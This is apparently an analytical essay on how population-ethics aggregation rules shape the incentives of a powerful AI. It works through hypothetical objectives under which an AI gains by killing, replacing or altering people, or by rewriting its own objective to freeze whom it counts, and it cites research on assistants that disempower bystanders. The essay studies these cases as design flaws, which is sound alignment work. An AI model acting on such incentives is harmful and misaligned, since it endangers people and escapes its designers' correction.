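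| Critical level | One newcomer adds | One person with 100 units adds | Best plan if the dead leave the sum | Best plan if the dead stay in it, scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1,000 newcomers (total 900) | 1,000 newcomers (total 900) |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 newcomers (total 400) | 1,000 newcomers (total 395) |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1,000 newcomers (total 250) | 1,000 newcomers (total 243.5) |
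| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.15 | One person with all 1,000 units (total 0.03) | The ten people (total −1.5) |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Nobody (total 0) | The ten people (total −2) |

If $c$ is 0.95 and the sum excludes the dead, the AI does best by killing nine of the ten people and giving the survivor everything. Her score rises to just under 0.98, which makes the total slightly positive.

No other choice of $c$ solves the problem. To stop the AI from making newcomers out of spare resources, $c$ has to be at least as high as the newcomers' score. If the newcomers score higher than people do, $c$ is also higher than people's scores, so every person counts against the total.

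A slightly wider range of $c$ works when newcomers use resources that people need, because the people's losses also count against creating them. A newcomer that needs 100 units lowers the ten people's total by about 0.17 points. If $c$ is 0.75, the newcomer adds only 0.15, so the AI doesn't create it, while each of the ten still adds 0.05. This works as long as the dead stay in the sum. A newcomer that needs 1 unit lowers the people's total by only 0.0016 points, so preventing its creation would require a $c$ of at least 0.8984, well above the people's 0.8.

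Raising $c$ also changes which newcomers the AI prefers. With a plain sum, it prefers the minimal design from the earlier comparison, which needs 0.2 units and scores 0.2. If $c$ is 0.5, each of those beings lowers the total, so the AI instead makes 250 beings of the richer design, which needs 4 units and scores 3, for a total of 625. Anyone who dislikes vast numbers of meagre lives would consider this an improvement, but the ten people still get nothing. The AI still makes the richer beings if $c$ is 0.95. To rule out creating new beings, a designer would have to set $c$ above the highest score that any possible design could reach, which is impossible if scores have no upper limit.

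Hong adds that anyone who set $c$ far enough above the welfare of his "supers" to prevent replacement should favour extinction. In the ten-person example, ten supers who score 80 each can replace one person who scores 0.8, and only a $c$ above 88.8 would prevent this. If $c$ is 85, the supers count as −5 each, or −50 in total, but the person they replace counted as −84.2, so the replacement still raises the total.

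### Lifetime scores and births

Blackorby and colleagues use lifetime scores, which stay in the sum after death, so that their rule does not recommend killing. In one of their examples, $c$ is 2 and two people have lifetime scores of 4 and 1, so the total is $(4-2)+(1-2)=1$. Killing the second person would reduce both her lifetime score and the total to 0, so the rule counts her death as a loss. But the total would have been 2 if she had never existed, so the rule also counts her birth as a loss.

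With lifetime scores and a $c$ of 0.95, an AI would look after the ten people but try to stop them from having children. A child who scored 0.8 would lower the total by 0.15, unless the child raised other people's scores by more than that. If the AI succeeded, humanity would die out with the present generation. Nobody would have to die early, but hardly anyone who wanted to protect people from replacement would be satisfied with this outcome.

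A positive critical level has another drawback, which Blackorby and colleagues, following the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, call the "sadistic conclusion". Suppose $c$ is 30. One person at −30 counts as −60, while four people at 10 together count as −80, so the rule ranks one life of suffering above four lives worth living. Blackorby and colleagues accept this because they consider it more important that unaffected people make no difference. They add that the problem rarely matters in practice. If any available option puts the average score of everyone who ever lives above $c$, the best option will also have an average above $c$, so nobody will have to choose between options that fall below it.

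This reply is reasonable when $c$ is modest. It is much weaker when $c$ is high enough to keep out designed newcomers, because most ordinary populations then fall below $c$. If $c$ is 0.95 and the AI must create either one miserable being at −0.9 or thirteen people at 0.8, it chooses the miserable being, because that lowers the total by 1.85, while creating the thirteen people lowers it by 1.95.

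### A level that depends on population size

Blackorby and colleagues also consider critical levels that change as the population grows. A designer could use this to favour the people who already exist, by subtracting nothing for the first ten beings and 0.95 for each one after that. The ten people would then add 8 to the total, and any newcomer scoring 0.9 would lower it.

The lower level applies to the first ten places, whoever occupies them. If the dead leave the sum, the AI can kill eight people, fill their places with newcomers and give the two survivors 496 units each, which raises the total to about 9.1. If the dead stay in the sum, killing someone doesn't free a place, so the ten are safe. But then every child born later faces the level of 0.95, just as a newcomer would.

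Blackorby and colleagues reject such rules because the rules make particular population sizes morally special. They imagine a parent who could either help a disabled child or have a second child. With one set of levels they try, the better choice depends on whether Euclid, who has no connection to the family, had an identical twin. Helping the first child is better if he did, and having a second is better if he had no siblings.

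### Scores that cannot rise above zero

A designer could avoid guessing how well newcomers might score by setting the critical level at the highest score any being could have. A being with a perfect score then adds nothing, and every other being lowers the total. For preference satisfaction, this means counting only frustrated wants, as Fehige suggests. A similar rule for welfare would count only suffering.

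This removes the reward for creation, whatever the newcomers are like. In the ten-person example, where no score can exceed 1, a newcomer that scores 0.9 counts as −0.1. A being that only wants the Moon to keep orbiting the Earth counts as 0, and if it uses resources that people need, creating it lowers the total. The AI would still create newcomers that helped existing beings enough, but it would have no reason to create them for their own scores.

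But the highest possible total is zero, which an empty world already has. If the dead no longer count toward the total, the AI gains most by killing all ten people, as in the earlier case where every score dropped by 1. It no longer has a reason to replace them, but only because killing them already brings the total to its maximum.

Keeping the dead in the sum helps, but how much depends on how frustration builds up over a life. Suppose a woman's frustrated wants subtract 0.2 points a year and she has forty years left. Killing her would prevent 8 points of frustration but would frustrate her wish to go on living, so the AI would spare her only if that wish counted for more than 8 points. A designer could give the wish a much larger weight, but nearly everyone wants to live longer than they can. Each birth would then lead to a large loss when the person died, and the AI would have an even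 stronger reason to prevent births.

The AI could also remove wishes. If one of the ten people has 1,000 wishes and 800 of them are satisfied, deleting the other 200 gives her a perfect score without satisfying any more of them.

### Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power

The measure of human power that Heitzig and Potham propose also treats a perfect score as the point at which a new human adds nothing. They have a different aim, which is to stop an AI from giving more power to people who already have a lot while others lose theirs. Their formula for the power of a whole population is

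$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of human $h$ in bits, and $\xi$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. The sum includes only humans.

The formula is easiest to follow when $\xi$ is 1. A person who can reliably attain any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits and adds $1/k$ to the sum. Because of the minus sign, $P$ rises when the sum falls, so the AI tries to minimize the sum. Raising someone from two goals to four reduces it by 1/4, while raising someone from 100 goals to 200 reduces it by only 1/200.

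The formula also protects a person's last choice. If someone goes from two goals to one, her fraction rises from 1/2 to 1. Another person with two goals would reduce his own fraction by less than 1/2, however much power he gained, so his gain can't make up for her loss. Larger values of $\xi$ give stronger protection. If $\xi$ is 10, even gains to 1,023 other people who start with two goals each can't make up for her loss.

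Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms, meaning conditions that they want any measure of the population's power to meet:

- $P$ depends only on how much power people have, not on who has it, and it rises whenever one person's power rises and nobody else's changes. People whose power is the same under two options don't affect which option ranks higher. It follows that $P$ must come from applying some function $f$ to each person's power and adding up the results.
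- Adding an "all powerful" human, whose power grows without limit, doesn't change $P$. This makes $f$ the same for populations of every size, and means that $f$ approaches zero as a person's power grows.
- Delaying the attainment of everyone's goals equally doesn't change the ranking, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises $P$. Together with the earlier conditions, these leave only functions of the form $-\alpha 2^{-\xi I_h}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.
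- If one person faces two situations that don't affect each other, the power she has in each adds up. This is where the logarithm comes from.

The axiom about the all-powerful human determines how $P$ changes when the population grows. If a new human has finite power, giving that person more and more power would keep raising $P$, but only towards the value it had before the person existed. Adding a human with finite power must therefore lower $P$, which means the axiom sets the critical level at infinity.

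### When the number of humans changes

Heitzig and Potham don't work out what their formula implies for births and deaths, and their appendices contain no rule for either. The values below come from applying the formula with $\xi$ set to 1.

| Humans in the sum | $P$ |
|---|---|
| Ten with 10 bits each | 6.68 |
| The same ten and one with 20 bits | About 0.00014 lower |
| The same ten and one newborn with 1 bit | 0.97 |
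| The same ten and 1,000 newcomers with 1 bit each | −8.97 |
| Nine with 10 bits each | 6.83 |
| Nine with 10 bits each and one with 0 bits | −0.01 |
| One with 10 bits | 10 |

An AI with this objective has no reason to create humans for the sake of their power, and it loses more the weaker they would be. Adding up bits does the reverse and rewards creating many beings with a few options each. But removing one of the ten people raises $P$, and removing nine raises it to 10. The sum falls to zero as the number of people does, so $P$ grows without limit. Heitzig and Potham use a softened choice rule, so their AI favours actions with better results without always picking the best, but that doesn't change which results count as better.

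Here too, whether the AI gains by killing people depends on whether the dead leave the sum. The closest case Heitzig and Potham discuss, in the supplement to their 2025 paper, is a robot that can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. A person in the coma stays in the sum with 0 bits, because the only goal left to her is staying alive. With the numbers they choose, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million. If the dead also stayed in the sum with 0 bits, killing one of the ten people would lower $P$ from 6.68 to −0.01.

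That would protect the living but make births look much worse. When $\xi$ is 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, as much as 1,024 people with 10 bits each combined. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so each birth would lead to a large, permanent loss.

The same problem arises over time. Heitzig and Potham combine the values of $P$ at successive moments with a similar formula, so each further moment with finite power lowers the long-term value. Suppose each moment counts for 1% less than the one before and the formula's other settings are all 1. The long-term value is then about 0.03 if ten people keep 10 bits of power each for ever, but 6.68 if the AI's model ends after the first moment. An AI would therefore gain by ending history, unless its model counted the moments after extinction as moments without power. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating each person's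 lifetime power before combining the results across people, but this doesn't help, because a longer life at the same power then scores lower than a shorter one.

A designer could drop the axiom about the all-powerful human and choose a finite critical level. With a level of 5 bits and $\xi$ at 1, each person would add $2^{-5} - 2^{-I_h}$ to a total that the AI tries to raise. People with 10 bits would then raise the total by about 0.03 each. Newcomers with 20 bits would also add about 0.03 each, so the AI could again raise the total by creating a thousand of them.

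Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door experiment used a small grid and counted every open square as a possible goal. It had only one simulated human, so the sum over people had a single term. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how the formula combines people or responds to newcomers.

Heitzig and Potham expect the question of who counts as human to arise at large scale. The answer matters a great deal because a single person with very little power can determine most of the result. If nine people have 10 bits of power each and a tenth person is in a permanent coma, $P$ is −0.01. Defining "human" to exclude the patient would raise $P$ to 6.83 without anyone gaining power.

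## Changing how the scores are combined

A designer can keep the same zero point but do something other than simply adding the scores. The objective could average them, use only the lowest, or give high scores less weight. Unless stated otherwise, newcomers in the examples below again need 1 unit and score 0.9.

### The average

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) discusses a powerful AI that tries to maximise average utility, regardless of how many people there are. In the ten-person example, the average starts at 0.8, so a newcomer who scores 0.9 raises it. If the original ten count towards the average whatever happens to them, the AI does best by creating about 510 newcomers. This raises the average to 0.895 but leaves each of the ten with 49 units and a score of 0.66. The AI stops there because taking more from the ten would lower the average by more than further newcomers would raise it.

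If the average leaves out the dead, the AI does better by killing nine people and giving the survivor all 1,000 units. She scores 0.976, which is higher than the average for any mix of survivors and newcomers. But if the AI can also make the richer design from earlier, which needs 4 units and scores 3, it gets the highest average by killing all ten people and making those beings instead. The average is 3 whether it makes one of them or 250.

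Averaging rules out some newcomers that a plain sum rewards. The minimal design that scores 0.2 lowers the average, and so does an ordinary eleventh person who takes an equal share. Averaging also lowers the limit on how much a newcomer can need and still be worth making. For one that scores 0.9, the limit falls from about 388 units under the plain sum to about 60.

These results assume that nobody outside the example counts. An average over everyone who ever lives also includes people and animals whom the AI can't affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves that as this background population grows, averaging comes to rank the AI's options the same way as a critical-level sum whose critical level is the background's average score. When the number of beings $N$ is huge, a newcomer who scores $s$ changes an average of $a$ by roughly $(s-a)/N$. The AI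 therefore gains from any newcomer who scores above $a$, and adding many of them hardly changes $a$.

In the example, forty earlier people who scored 0 are enough to make the AI spend all 1,000 units on newcomers and leave the ten with nothing. The real background population is far larger. Tarsney and Thomas estimate how many mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and even after reducing that number to allow for the mammals' smaller brains and shorter lives, they get more than a thousand times the present human population.

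This dependence also lets outsiders manipulate an averaging AI. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can only exchange messages. The Andromedans breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send proof. Average welfare across the two galaxies falls close to zero, and the Milky Way's inhabitants start to act almost like total utilitarians.

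### The lowest score

*The Economics of p(doom)* also considers an AI whose only goal is to make the worst-off individual as well off as possible. This AI would redistribute resources until everyone was equally well off, which in the example means 100 units and a score of 0.8 each. A newcomer can't raise the lowest score just by existing, so the AI would create new beings only if they helped the existing ten.

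Removing people can raise the lowest score, though. If the objective stops counting people once they die, the AI again kills nine people and gives everything to the survivor, or kills all ten if it can make a being that scores 3. If the objective counts the dead as scoring 0, killing anyone lowers the lowest score to 0, so the AI has no reason to kill any of the ten.

That safety disappears if the count includes everyone who has ever lived. Somebody in the past had a dreadful life that nothing the AI does can change, so the lowest score is the same under every plan. The AI therefore has no reason to feed the ten rather than starve them.

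A rule called leximin avoids this by comparing the worst-off beings first and, if they tie, the next worst off. It needs a further rule for populations of different sizes. In the version that Tarsney and Thomas define, adding a being at a chosen critical level makes a population neither better nor worse, so one can add imaginary beings at that level to the smaller population until the two are the same size.

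In the example, the best plan depends heavily on the level, even with the dead kept in at 0. If the level is 0, the best plan creates 999 newcomers and leaves the ten with a tenth of a unit each. An imaginary being at 0 counts as the worst off, so replacing it with a real newcomer takes priority over any benefit to people already above 0. If the level is 0.5, the AI creates 749 newcomers and keeps the ten just above 0.5. If it is 0.8, the ten keep everything. Under leximin, no number of newcomers can justify pushing somebody below the level, whereas in a critical-level sum enough newcomers can outweigh any loss.

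This has two drawbacks. The birth of a child who would score below the critical level counts as a loss, as it does under a critical-level sum. The smallest gain to the worst-off person also outweighs much larger losses to people who are better off. Suppose that, because of an illness, one of the ten needs 400 times as many units as the others to reach the same score. Under leximin, she would get about 978 of the 1,000 units, and the other nine would get fewer than 3 each.

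### Giving less weight to high scores

Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the worse off, but it is less extreme because large enough gains for the well off can still outweigh them. One version adds up the square roots of the scores.

This change does little for the ten. Using one unit to create a newcomer who scores 0.9 adds about 0.95 to the new total, while dividing that unit among the ten when they have nothing adds about 0.63. The AI therefore still makes a thousand newcomers.

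Giving priority to the worse off can even strengthen the incentive to create new beings. If newcomers need 100 units each, an AI maximising the plain sum makes seven and leaves each person 30 units, while one maximising the sum of square roots makes eight and leaves each person 20. The square root reduces the value of keeping a comfortable person comfortable, but a newcomer adds its whole score, starting from zero. For the same reason, prioritarians have to accept the replacements that Hong describes.

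### A ceiling on each being

Another way to limit high scores is to ignore any points above a ceiling. The utility monster from earlier gains 0.05 points from every unit and under a plain sum gets all 1,000. With a ceiling of 1 point, the AI gives it 20 units and then has no reason to give it more. The ten people keep 98 units each, so the loss makes little difference to them.

But if the AI can copy the monster, it makes fifty, gives each of them 20 units, and reaches a total of 50, the same as the single monster reached without the ceiling. The ten again get nothing. The thousand ordinary newcomers score 0.9 each, so they never reach the ceiling.

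Lowering the ceiling doesn't help. Suppose it is 0.8 and the AI has 2,000 units. The ten people reach the ceiling with the first thousand, and anything more the AI gives them doesn't count. The AI then has no better use for the other thousand than making newcomers, even ones that take a great many units to make.

Heitzig and Potham say that part of their measure of human power avoids domination by utility monsters because it ranges only from 0 to 1. That part is a person's ability to attain one particular goal, where 1 means the person has already attained it. The range stops any single goal from counting for too much, but it doesn't limit how many people count or a person's total power, which keeps growing as the person can attain more goals. If a designer used the same measure but simply added up everyone's power, many people who could each attain a few goals would again outscore one person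 who could attain a great many. The formula that combines people's power, rather than the 0-to-1 range, removes the reward for a larger population in Heitzig and Potham's objective, and it has the drawbacks already described.

### A ceiling on numbers

To limit crowds, the ceiling has to apply to numbers. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the thought that population growth matters more when there are few people than when there are many. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed the same kind of rule, which philosophers call a variable-value view. According to Greaves, in *Population axiology*, such a rule multiplies the average score by a function of the population size $N$. The function rises with $N$, but more and more slowly, and levels off below some limit. One simple choice is

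$$V = \bar{s} \times g(N), \qquad g(N) = \frac{100N}{N+100}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $g$ approaches 100. For small populations, $g(N)$ is close to $N$, so $V$ is close to the plain total. For very large ones, $g$ hardly changes, so $V$ behaves like the average.

Suppose the AI makes newcomers from spare resources while the ten stay at 0.8. The first newcomer adds 0.75 to $V$, the 101st adds 0.21 and the 1,001st adds 0.007. $V$ stays below 90 however many newcomers the AI makes. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a population of lives barely worth living has a tiny average and $g$ can't grow enough to make up for it.

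But the ten people do no better when newcomers use resources that the ten need. Even if the dead still count as 0, the AI makes a thousand newcomers, and $V$ rises from 7.3 to 81. The thousandth newcomer adds very little, but in such a large population the ten people's scores also count for very little. The formula reduces to 100 times the total divided by $N+100$, so it ranks plans as an average would if it included 100 extra beings that score 0. Lowering the limit from 100 to 10 leaves the ten at 0.36, with about 859 newcomers. Whatever the limit, this formula leaves them worse off than the plain average, which left them at 0.66.

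A designer would also have trouble choosing the limit. For births to still count for much in a world of billions, $g$ must keep rising steadily into the billions, but then it barely discounts the first million digital minds. If $g$ levels off early, the rule can count new good lives as a loss and can rank adding miserable lives above adding good ones, two problems that Greaves points out with averaging.

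A variant called Geometrism avoids both of those problems and the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks everyone with a positive score from best off to worst off and gives each score slightly less weight than the one before. But its inventor, Theodore Sider, didn't propose it seriously, because it favours inequality. If Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20, Geometrism counts moving 40 points from Jim to Bob as a change for the worse. It would also be very bad for the ten people, because newcomers at 0.9 would rank above them and reduce the weight their scores get.

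### Hong's group prioritarianism

The ceiling on numbers doesn't protect the ten humans because it counts them and the newcomers as one population. Hong proposes scoring the groups separately, so that a huge crowd of newcomers would use up the value of adding more newcomers without reducing the value of helping humans.

Hong is motivated partly by cases that don't involve AI. In one, a nature reserve would give a hundred polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would wipe out the bears and give a thousand humans 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would think it worse. Hong thinks fairness between groups can explain this judgment without counting anything except welfare, whereas the usual explanation is that biodiversity has value of its own.

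With two groups, humans and super-beneficiaries, the calculation first adds up the welfare in each group, giving $W_h$ and $W_s$. It then passes each group's total through a function $g$ that flattens as welfare rises, and adds the results:

$$O = g(W_h) + g(W_s)$$

Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and $g$ is the square root. Giving humans their first resources raises $O$ steeply, while taking those resources from the super-beneficiaries barely lowers it, because their total welfare is already so high. $O$ is highest when humans get about 0.1% of the resources. If the super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, that share falls to 0.01%, which is the share Bostrom and Shulman suggested. If $g$ is the logarithm, the best division is about half and half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

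| Rule applied to the example | Newcomers | Units left per person | Score per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups, square root | About 970 | About 3 | 0.11 |
| Groups, logarithm | About 691 | About 31 | 0.55 |

Even with the logarithm, the ten get less than half of the units. This is because each extra unit here does less for a person than the last, whereas Hong assumes that welfare grows in proportion to resources. With the square root, the ten survive on very little. Hong's theory rules out giving humans nothing, but how much they get depends almost entirely on a function he leaves open.

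The result also depends on what counts as a group. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and something like the plain sum if everybody belongs to one group. Hong doesn't fully define a group, but he suggests looking for features that help explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries but not people with different numbers of hairs. This isn't a strict requirement, since a language minority can be a group even if its members are as well off as everyone else. Some features linked to welfare also don't qualify. For example, people who are exactly as well off as Bob don't form a group, because nobody thinks they deserve extra resources for that reason. Hong accepts that we have to settle such cases partly by asking which ways of sharing resources seem fair.

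Parfit objected that averaging could make it wrong for us to have children if the ancient Egyptians had lives far better than ours, so we would have to study Egyptology to find out. Hong's theory also faces a similar objection, because whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off non-Egyptian could depend on how the Egyptians' ancestors lived. Hong replies that this never makes it bad to give the bar or continue a group, and that past treatment should matter, as it does when a country pays reparations.

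Hong worries most about an objection involving a few extremely rich royals and an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The poor are so numerous that their group can have the higher total. The theory may then rank creating one more royal with a mediocre life above doubling the welfare of every poor person. Hong could avoid this by using a variable-value rule inside each group. But he is also willing to accept it, because humans are few compared with insects, and a rule that always favoured the larger group might give the insects everything.

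### Whether an AI could invent new groups

Any function $g$ that flattens in this way rewards splitting groups. With square roots, the thousand newcomers count for 30 as a single group but 300 as a hundred groups of ten. In Hong's human example, a society oppresses its bald members very slightly, which turns one group into two and raises the total, a result he calls ridiculous.

Hong therefore adds a principle that outcomes containing different groups are not comparable, so creating a group makes the world neither better nor worse. This removes the reward for splitting and for creating the first super-beneficiaries. Humans still have a claim once super-beneficiaries exist. Hong counts humanity as a group in every future open to us, even one where it has died out, so he can still say that replacing humans with super-beneficiaries is worse than letting both live. But the principle also implies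 that creating a group by oppression isn't worse than leaving people alone. A weaker principle that let other considerations count too could condemn the oppression, but it might also let the gain in total welfare justify replacing humanity.

The principle leaves one gap that matters for an AI. If each batch of ten super-beneficiaries that replaces a human forms a new group, no step in the replacement is worse than the one before. Hong answers that people can't really do this, because they would have to treat every batch completely differently. That is reasonable for human societies, but an AI that designs minds could give each batch its own language, customs and way of life, and make some batches much happier than others so that the differences explained their welfare. The theory would count this as neither a gain nor a loss.

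A designer could close this gap by fixing the groups in advance, with humans in one and everybody else in the other. This would protect humanity's share of the resources but not any particular human, because Hong adds up welfare within a group. The AI could look for newcomers that qualify as human, such as a human born with modest wants or, if the definition includes it, a detailed simulation of a brain. Such a newcomer can take the place of one of the ten whenever it produces more welfare from the same share.

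## Counting only a fixed list of beings

Putting humans in one group and everybody else in another still leaves room for new humans to take the place of old ones. A designer can prevent this by counting particular individuals instead of kinds. The objective then adds up the scores only of the beings on a *fixed list* $L$, which the designer settles in advance:

$$V_L(w) = \sum_{i \in L} s_i(w)$$

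Newcomers may exist, but their scores don't count. If the list contains the ten people in the example, a newcomer that doesn't help them only uses up their resources, so the AI creates no such newcomers and the total stays at 8. Killing people doesn't raise the total either, provided the dead stay on the list with a score of 0. Nine people sharing all 1,000 units would total only about 7.35. Any extra resources also go to the ten. With 2,000 units, each gets 200 and scores 0.89.

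The fixed list also leaves out newcomers who suffer. Suppose the AI can make a being that is in constant pain, scores −0.9 and produces 10 units more than it uses. An AI maximizing a plain sum wouldn't make this being, because it would subtract 0.9 while the ten beings on the list would gain less than 0.02 in total. With the fixed list, only the gain counts, so the AI makes as many of these beings as it can. A designer could discourage this without rewarding creation by subtracting newcomers' negative scores while still ignoring their positive ones.

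Alteration is harder to prevent because it involves only people on the list. If the AI can alter the ten people so that each needs only one unit to score 0.9, the total rises from 8 to 9 and 990 units remain. The total would still rise to 9 if altering each person took 99 of those remaining units. If the score measures empowerment, altering people might just mean connecting a memory chip to their nerves.

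### An AI that counts whoever is alive

People are born and die, so a designer might prefer a list that keeps up with them. Dai considers one in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, as a way to prevent replacement. The argument against it has four steps:

1. The AI counts the preferences of everyone who exists when it makes a decision. Newcomers add nothing to that total, so replacing people doesn't raise it.
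2. By next year some people will have died and others will have been born, so the AI expects its objective to change.
3. Next year's AI will serve partly different people, so it will do worse by this year's objective than it could have done.
4. If the AI can rewrite its own program, it can avoid this loss. It makes itself count, permanently, only the people who exist at the moment of rewriting.

Suppose one of the ten people is about to have a child. Once the child is born, the AI will count it too and divide the units among eleven people, so the original ten will total 7.84 instead of 8. Before the birth, the AI still counts only the ten, and it can avoid this loss by rewriting itself so that it never counts the child. If it can't rewrite itself, it could try to prevent the birth. The loss would be much larger if somebody else were about to switch on a thousand newcomers that each score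 0.9 on 1 unit, because an AI that started counting them would give them all the units.

Deaths have a similar effect. The woman who wanted her oak to stand for a hundred years would drop off the list when she died, and next year's AI could fell the tree. Today's AI counts her wish, which gives it another reason to rewrite itself.

Mitchell_Porter, a commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, objected that only a badly programmed AI would switch from counting whoever exists at the time to counting today's people for ever, because those are different objectives. That is true of an AI that judges each year by the people who exist in that year. But such an AI counts newcomers as soon as they exist, so it can again raise its total by creating a thousand satisfied newcomers next year.

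The same instability affects an attempt to stop the AI from altering people. Stuart Armstrong suggested in the discussion that the AI should judge each decision by what people want now, ignoring any change the decision makes to their wants. This works for a single decision. If the AI remade the ten people and gave them 1 unit each, they would score only about 0.38 in total by their present wants, so it would leave them alone. But Armstrong wanted the AI to update as people changed. If it industrialised a tribe at the tribe's request, it would then follow the industrialised tribe's wants. Another commenter, JustinShovelain, asked what would stop the AI from rewriting itself to follow people's present wants for ever. Armstrong conceded that the idea didn't work as he had hoped. If the designers accept the rewriting, the AI may still be pursuing a girl's wishes from when the list closed, at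 age six, when she is fifty.

An AI can be inconsistent over time even if the people and their tastes stay the same. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves this kind of inconsistency for groups whose members discount the future at different rates and must all share one stream of consumption. Any way of combining their preferences is time inconsistent if it is efficient and doesn't make one member a dictator. Suppose that each year's delay reduces a benefit to 90% of its value for one person and to 50% for another. An AI that adds up their valuations today prefers giving them 13 points each in eleven years to 10 points each in ten years. In the tenth year, it values the smaller benefit at 20 points in total and the larger one, still a year away, at 18.2, so it chooses the smaller one. To prevent such reversals, designers would have to fix the date of the valuations as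 well as the list of people.

### One generation and the rest of the future

Dai mainly objects that a permanent list would let the preferences of whoever was alive on some arbitrary date shape the entire future, which few utilitarians would want. Suppose nine people in the ten-person example die of old age and leave forty descendants. The AI gives all 1,000 units to the last survivor, who scores 0.98, because sharing them equally with the descendants would leave her at 0.49. If the score is welfare or empowerment, the AI can't change the total after she dies, so it still has no reason to help the descendants.

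A commenter called wedrifid replied that the permanent list gives the right outcome, because many people now alive care about later generations and an AI that satisfies their preferences will take that concern into account. Kutta went further, arguing that present people's preferences already cover everything that ought to count, including future people and some animals.

This reply is fairly strong if the score is preference satisfaction. If the last survivor wants her grandchildren to eat, the AI has a reason to feed them. The reply is much weaker for the other scores. An AI that counts her welfare could give her all the food and falsely tell her that the grandchildren are thriving, which might make her just as happy. An AI that counts her empowerment ignores her wish. Even with preference satisfaction, the descendants depend on someone else's goodwill, and the AI might find it easier to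 alter the survivor so that she stops caring about them.

Dai suggested that Hanson's approach might avoid giving one generation so much power. It would count the preferences of past people, future people, and people who could exist but never will. Every possible being is then on the list whatever the AI does, so creating someone doesn't add to it.

The unsolved problem is how much weight each possible being should get. RobinZ pointed out that the preferences cancel out if every being gets equal weight. If each being instead counts in proportion to its chance of existing, the AI can give more weight to easily satisfied beings by making them more likely to exist, which brings back the incentive to create them. Another commenter, Nanani, doubted that anyone could find out what absent people want, and thought living people's preferences should get more weight because they are more certain.

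Hanson treats the choice of list as a question about who is party to an implicit deal, and calls the view "dealism". He warned that designers who ignore possible creatures may go on to ignore future ones, then animals, then people they consider stupid, until only they and their friends count. But when Dai asked why a deal would include animals, which have little to offer, Hanson answered that creatures get weight both for what they can offer and because others with something to offer care about them. Merely possible people can't offer anything, so under this rule they would get weight only through existing people who care about them, as on wedrifid's view, and influential people's concerns would count for more. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), calls dealism absurd and adds that the deals Hanson proposes consistently fail to attract takers.

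### A list with one name

For some existing AI assistants, the list contains only the user. Researchers have trained them to increase that user's empowerment without working out what the user wants. Heitzig and Potham describe two ways to train such assistants when empowerment is too hard to calculate. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) used the variety of situations a person would end up in by acting at random. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to tell examples that belong together from examples that don't.

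An assistant like this gains nothing by creating other beings, except as helpers for its user. But it also gains nothing by leaving resources for anyone else. If only one of the ten people is on the list, she gets all 1,000 units and the other nine starve.

An assistant can harm bystanders without being hostile to them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team can't organise its own work. They also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose power overall, compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Suppose the trained assistant takes 20 more actions than the reference that help the user but reduce the bystander's power by at least 0.1 bits each, and everything else it does restores at most 1 bit. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit overall.

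The size of the risk depends on what the assistant is trained to do for its user. In one set of simulated worlds, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When Yang and colleagues trained it to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% when they trained it to increase the user's empowerment. They suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-trained assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

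Adding the bystander to the list helped, as described earlier. But Yang and colleagues note that no objective standard determines how much weight each person should get, and that an assistant may not know what every bystander can do.

### Everyone alive today

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a list of all living humans in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is an aim for a superintelligent AI. It starts from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

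CEV doesn't simply add up preferences. Strong opposition from 10% of people can block something that 60% mildly favour, and the AI needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. An AI following CEV would create new beings if people's extrapolated wishes favoured doing so, not because those beings would be satisfied.

CEV also offers an answer to Dai's worry about one generation, because it fixes whose minds the AI starts from but not their opinions. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and expects that even many opponents of slavery would have been horrified by interracial marriage. He doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. CEV is therefore meant to include the moral progress people would make, and to let humanity replace the procedure with a better one. However, Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment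 target)* describes CEV as far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence.

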